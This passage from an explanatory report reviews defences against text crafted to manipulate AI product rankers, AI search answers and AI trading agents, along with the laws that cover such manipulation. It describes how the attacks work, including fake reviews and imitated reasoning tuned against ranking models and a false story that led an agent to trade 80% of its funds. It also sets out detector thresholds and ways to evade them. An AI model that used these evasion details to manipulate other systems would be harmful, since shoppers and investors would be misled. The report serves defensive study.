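where m is the score of the strongest technique. This formula applies only when m is at least 0.65. The system flags a listing that scores 0.55 or more and moves it to the bottom of the ranking. If the strongest technique scores 0.7, b is 0.53 and the listing passes. If it scores 0.8, b is 0.59 and the system flags it. The model scores in steps of 0.1, so in practice one technique at 0.8 is enough. The platform can then tell the seller which technique caused the problem.

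Two smaller checks look for unnatural strings and for listings that exaggerate their relevance. The table shows how often the whole system flagged different kinds of text.

| Text | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Honest listings and web passages | 1.2% |
| Honest listings rewritten for style | 1.7% |
| Fake reviews tuned against the ranking model | 96.2% |
| Imitations of a shopper's reasoning, tuned the same way | 89.6% |
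| Invented expert quotations | 69.8% |
| Added statistics | 2.7% |
| Keyword stuffing | 1.9% |
| A list of every conceivable use for the product | 0.8% |

SCI-Defense blocked 449 of the 467 tuned texts that had pushed a product or page into the top three. It caught 100% of the fake reviews and 98% of the imitated reasoning on Amazon, but only 77% and 50% on web pages. It also missed most texts that made a product seem relevant without arguing for it. Listing every conceivable use for a product still improved its rank in 17.5% of searches.

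A much cruder rule, flagging anything longer than 3,437 characters, did nearly as well on the tuned texts. It caught 80% of the fake reviews and 87% of the imitated reasoning, with 1.1% false alarms. An attacker can evade the length rule by writing less, but the earlier ranking tests showed that shortening these texts removes most of their effect. At its normal setting, SCI-Defense also did little to stop the shortened texts, which reached the top three in 17.5–19% of cases without the defence and 15–19% with it.

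That is the closest the study comes to testing an attacker who adapts. Nobody has tested SCI-Defense against a writer who knows the scoring rules and keeps every technique at 0.7. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the listings and judged them, which may have made detection easier. One of the researchers' affiliations is TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the system.

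A platform could instead rewrite every listing in neutral language or cut each one to 500 characters. In a smaller test with 105 successful attacks, rewriting blocked 98, while cutting and SCI-Defense each blocked 104. But rewriting and cutting pushed 4.0–4.5% of honest listings out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

### Demoting optimized pages

In September 2026, Li and colleagues presented GEO Defender, a two-part defence against pages rewritten for AI search engines without changing the facts. The first part retrains the reranker on sets of three pages: an original page, its optimized version, and another honest page on the same question. The reranker learns to put both honest pages above the optimized one. The second part is written advice for the model that writes the answer. Another model compiles this advice by comparing the defence's successes with its failures,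 and includes examples of honest pages that look suspicious.

The researchers built the defence from 36 examples and tested it on 616. Five recent models used the rewritten page as a source in an average of 50.3% of answers without the defence and 6.2% with it. A fixed warning in the prompt reduced the average only to 47.0%. The defence also worked against four rewriting methods that the researchers had not used to build it, though less consistently against two of them. None of these methods was designed to get around the defence, so the test provides little evidence about attackers who adapt.

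With GEO Defender, answers used honest pages 94% as much as they did when no page had been manipulated. Without it, the figure was 88%, so the defence doesn't simply make models ignore their sources. The study doesn't report a false-alarm rate.

However, the honest pages in the test hadn't gone through the same rewriting. A clinic that hires a consultant to add accurate statistics to its website could end up with a page very similar to the attacks, and GEO Defender would probably demote it. Li and colleagues accept that optimization and manipulation differ in intent, not in mechanism. The harm to honest sites that optimize is therefore unknown, and could be large.

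### How many alerts would be correct?

When manipulation is rare, a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 page in 1,000 is manipulated, and a detector catches 95% of manipulated pages and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 pages, 100 are manipulated and the detector catches 95. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 honest pages, so only 95 of its 2,093 alerts (about 4.5%) are correct.

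The same problem affects SCI-Defense. About 94% of its alerts in the experiment were correct, because the test set contained one attack for every five honest texts. With one attack per 1,000 pages and the same error rates, only about 7% would be correct.

This makes automatic demotion hard to justify unless manipulation is common, as it may be in some product categories. Alerts are more useful for choosing which pages to check again. If a second check had the same error rates as the detector in the example and made independent mistakes, about 69% of the pages that failed both would be manipulated. Real checks will do worse, because an honest but pushy sales page is likely to fail both.

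### What the text cannot show

If two posts both say "CEO arrested overnight" but only one is true, a filter that checks only the wording can't block the false one without also blocking the true one. Wang and Saxena make this argument about trading agents. If false and true reports have the same form, a filter that blocks 90% of the false ones will also block about 90% of the true ones.

Better training can't solve this, because a false post can read just like a true one. Wang and Saxena's agent responded to named sources and signs of urgency, which genuine breaking news also has. A classifier could recognise some fakes from their text, including many of the paid articles on Seeking Alpha, but a careful attacker can copy the form of a real report.

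Provenance is verifiable evidence, from outside the text, of who published something and when. A publisher can provide it with a digital signature. The publisher's software combines the text with a secret key to produce a code, which anyone can check with a matching public key. If somebody changes a word or the date, the check fails.

Signatures could have prevented some of the earlier accidents and hoaxes. With a signed date, Google's crawler could have identified the United Airlines bankruptcy story it found in 2008 as being from 2002. A program that accepted only signed company announcements would have rejected the fake Emulex press release in 2000.

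The false White House tweet of 2013 shows the limit of this approach. Hackers sent it from the Associated Press's real account, so a program that checked the account would have found nothing wrong. Wang and Saxena write that a signature "binds origin, not truth", so if Twitter had automatically signed every post, the false tweet would have had a valid signature and looked even more trustworthy. A separate key, kept away from the account's password, might have stopped the hackers, unless they had stolen it too.

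Provenance checks do little against gamed signals, since a company can sign a report it has worded to score well with software. Such checks can also exclude honest content, because an agent that acts only on signed company statements and official filings will ignore a true newspaper report about something the company is trying to hide.

### Waiting for a second source

Waiting for a second source could have helped in 2013. An Associated Press reporter announced the hack two minutes and 12 seconds after the false tweet, so a program that waited for confirmation would have found a denial.

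A program that only counted reputable sources would still have accepted the false tariff headline of April 2025, because CNBC and Reuters both repeated it. Wang and Saxena recommend requiring agreement between independent feeds, but they haven't tested this on their agent. The most successful defence they tested has several analysts report to one trader, which only compares different readings of the same feed.

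Cross-checking mainly helps against false claims. It doesn't catch true statements arranged to score well, and it rejects or delays honest claims that have only one source, including most newspaper scoops and much of what a small company says about a new product. Invented products succeed in AI answers because nobody else has written about them, but many real products also have no outside coverage in their first week.

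### Limiting the damage

An operator can also assume that some adversarial content will get through and limit what the agent may do with it. This works the same way against all three kinds of exploit and doesn't require rejecting any text. Wang and Saxena propose a cap on how much one unverified report can change a portfolio. In their backtest, each false story led the agent to trade about $16,000, or 80% of its available money. A 5% cap would reduce the trade to $1,000, and a 10% price move against it would cost $100 instead of $1,600. But the owner would also make much less from true reports that the agent couldn't verify.

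Spending caps are less helpful against small thefts. Most caps that let an agent buy anything at all would allow the $3 licence that the fake library page tried to sell to agents. An operator could require the user's approval for every payment to a new recipient, but this would remove some of the convenience that makes agents attractive.

As a last defence, exchanges in the United States stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. The 2013 tweet moved the index by less than 1%, too little to trigger this rule.

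Individual shares have tighter limits, which exchanges began to introduce in April 2013. Shares can't trade more than a set percentage, usually 5% or 10%, above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. These limits would probably have interrupted United's fall from about $12 to $3 in 2008, when Nasdaq halted trading only after the price had begun to recover.

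A trading pause applies whether news is true or false, so it gives people time to check a story but also prevents investors from selling when bad news is true. Five minutes may be too short, since the first denial of the United story came 13 or 23 minutes after the headline, depending on the account. But stopping trades limits the damage even if a false story has fooled every trading program in the market. AI search engines have nothing similar, because a bad recommendation produces no sudden price movement to set off a halt.

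### Google's spam policy and AI answers

Google's definition of spam used to cover techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its systems into ranking content highly. It now also includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", according to Schwartz's comparison of the old and new wording in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google says this only clarifies rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. The change came after a BBC investigation found that misleading web pages could influence AI Overviews and other companies' chatbots.

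Content can violate Google's policy because of its purpose alone, even if it contains no false statements and doesn't harm users. Google can lower a site's ranking or remove it from results. It can't fine anyone, and its penalties don't directly apply to ChatGPT or Perplexity.

Google hasn't said how it will enforce the rule on AI answers, as Search Engine Journal notes. A planted comment reads like ordinary advice and appears on a page that search engines have good reason to use. It is also unclear whom Google should punish. Demoting the Reddit thread would hurt the honest people who posted in it, and demoting the brand praised in the comment would let competitors get a brand punished by planting praise for it.

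Google also asks platforms to police their own pages. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* that in October 2026 Google extended its guidance on user-generated spam to tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps. Google itself can target mass-produced pages more easily. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, describes reports that a recent update focused on mass-generated AI pages.

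Penalties also differ by region. In the European Economic Area, Google doesn't impose manual penalties on pages that exploit a host site's reputation. It may instead rank them separately from the rest of the site, so that they no longer benefit from the host's reputation.

### False information that moves prices

The main US rule is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which appears in FindLaw's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*. It bans untrue statements of material fact, misleading omissions and fraudulent schemes "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security". The Supreme Court has held that a violation requires intent to deceive, although the rule's text doesn't mention intent, and most lower courts also accept recklessness. Investors who sue for damages must prove that they lost money, but the SEC doesn't have to prove that anyone did.

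EU law requires less proof of the writer's state of mind. Under the Market Abuse Regulation (*Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2014), a person commits market manipulation by spreading information that is likely to give a false or misleading signal about a security's price, supply or demand, if they knew or ought to have known that the information was false or misleading. The United Kingdom kept this wording after leaving the EU. Its financial regulator, the FCA, explains "ought to have known" in *MAR 1.8 Dissemination* in terms of what a normal and reasonable person would have known.

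Regulators have used these laws against false online news. In 2015 the SEC accused James Craig, a Scottish trader, of imitating two research firms on Twitter and posting false accusations against two companies. One company's shares fell 28% before Nasdaq halted trading, and the other's fell 16%. The SEC brought the case even though Craig made almost nothing from his trades.

Being deceived does not always excuse a publisher that spreads false information. In 2016 Bloomberg published headlines based on a fake press release about the construction company Vinci, whose shares fell by about 18%. The French regulator fined Bloomberg €5 million in 2019 because its journalists should have checked the release, and an appeal court later reduced the fine to €3 million. The decision could matter for companies whose AI systems republish news automatically.

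### Fake reviews and the sale of AI answers

Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned businesses from writing or selling reviews attributed to people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews written by AI. A business that buys fake reviews also breaks the rule if it knew or should have known they were fake. The invented review that moved an engine hose from tenth place to first would clearly break the rule if a real seller published it. EU consumer law has explicitly banned fake reviews since 2022.

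The FTC could act against fake reviews before it had this rule. In 2019 it settled a case against Cure Encapsulations, which it accused of paying for fake five-star Amazon reviews to game the rating of a weight-loss supplement. According to the FTC, the owner had told the seller of the reviews that the product needed an average of 4.3 stars to sell.

China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law bans false or misleading commercial promotion, and bans helping other businesses do it, for example through fake reviews. The law could therefore apply both to a company that invents a wristband's test results and to the agency that spreads them. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content, including text. The best-known action against GEO, however, was the state television broadcast in March 2026, which did not end the trade.

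### Where true but optimized text falls

The rules differ in what somebody has to prove.

| Rule | Must the text be false or misleading? | State of mind | Is actual harm required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's spam policy | No | Purpose of deceiving or manipulating | No |
| US Rule 10b-5 | Yes, or part of a fraudulent scheme | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness | Not when the SEC brings the case |
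| EU Market Abuse Regulation, on spreading information | Yes | Knew or ought to have known | No |
| US rule on fake reviews | Yes | Buyers of reviews: knew or should have known | No |

Accurate text optimized for machines, such as a report that avoids words software counts as negative, is mostly legal. The hardest case is a company that puts a lawsuit in the middle of a long report because it knows that its investors' software tends to overlook text there. A lawyer could argue that this placement makes the report misleading under Rule 10b-5, which takes the circumstances into account. The company could reply that it disclosed the lawsuit and that a reasonable investor could have found it. The company's argument seems stronger, because current law judges a report by what it tells a reasonable investor.

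Google's policy can apply to accurate text, but only if its purpose is manipulation. In its guide to AI search, Google tells site owners they don't need to rewrite pages for AI systems, but doesn't forbid it. A reranker trained like GEO Defender would be stricter, because it would demote rewritten pages whatever their purpose. Site owners might never find out, because they get no notice when a reranker moves a page from fourth place to ninth. By contrast, when Google imposes a manual penalty for exploiting a host's reputation, it notifies the site and allows an appeal.
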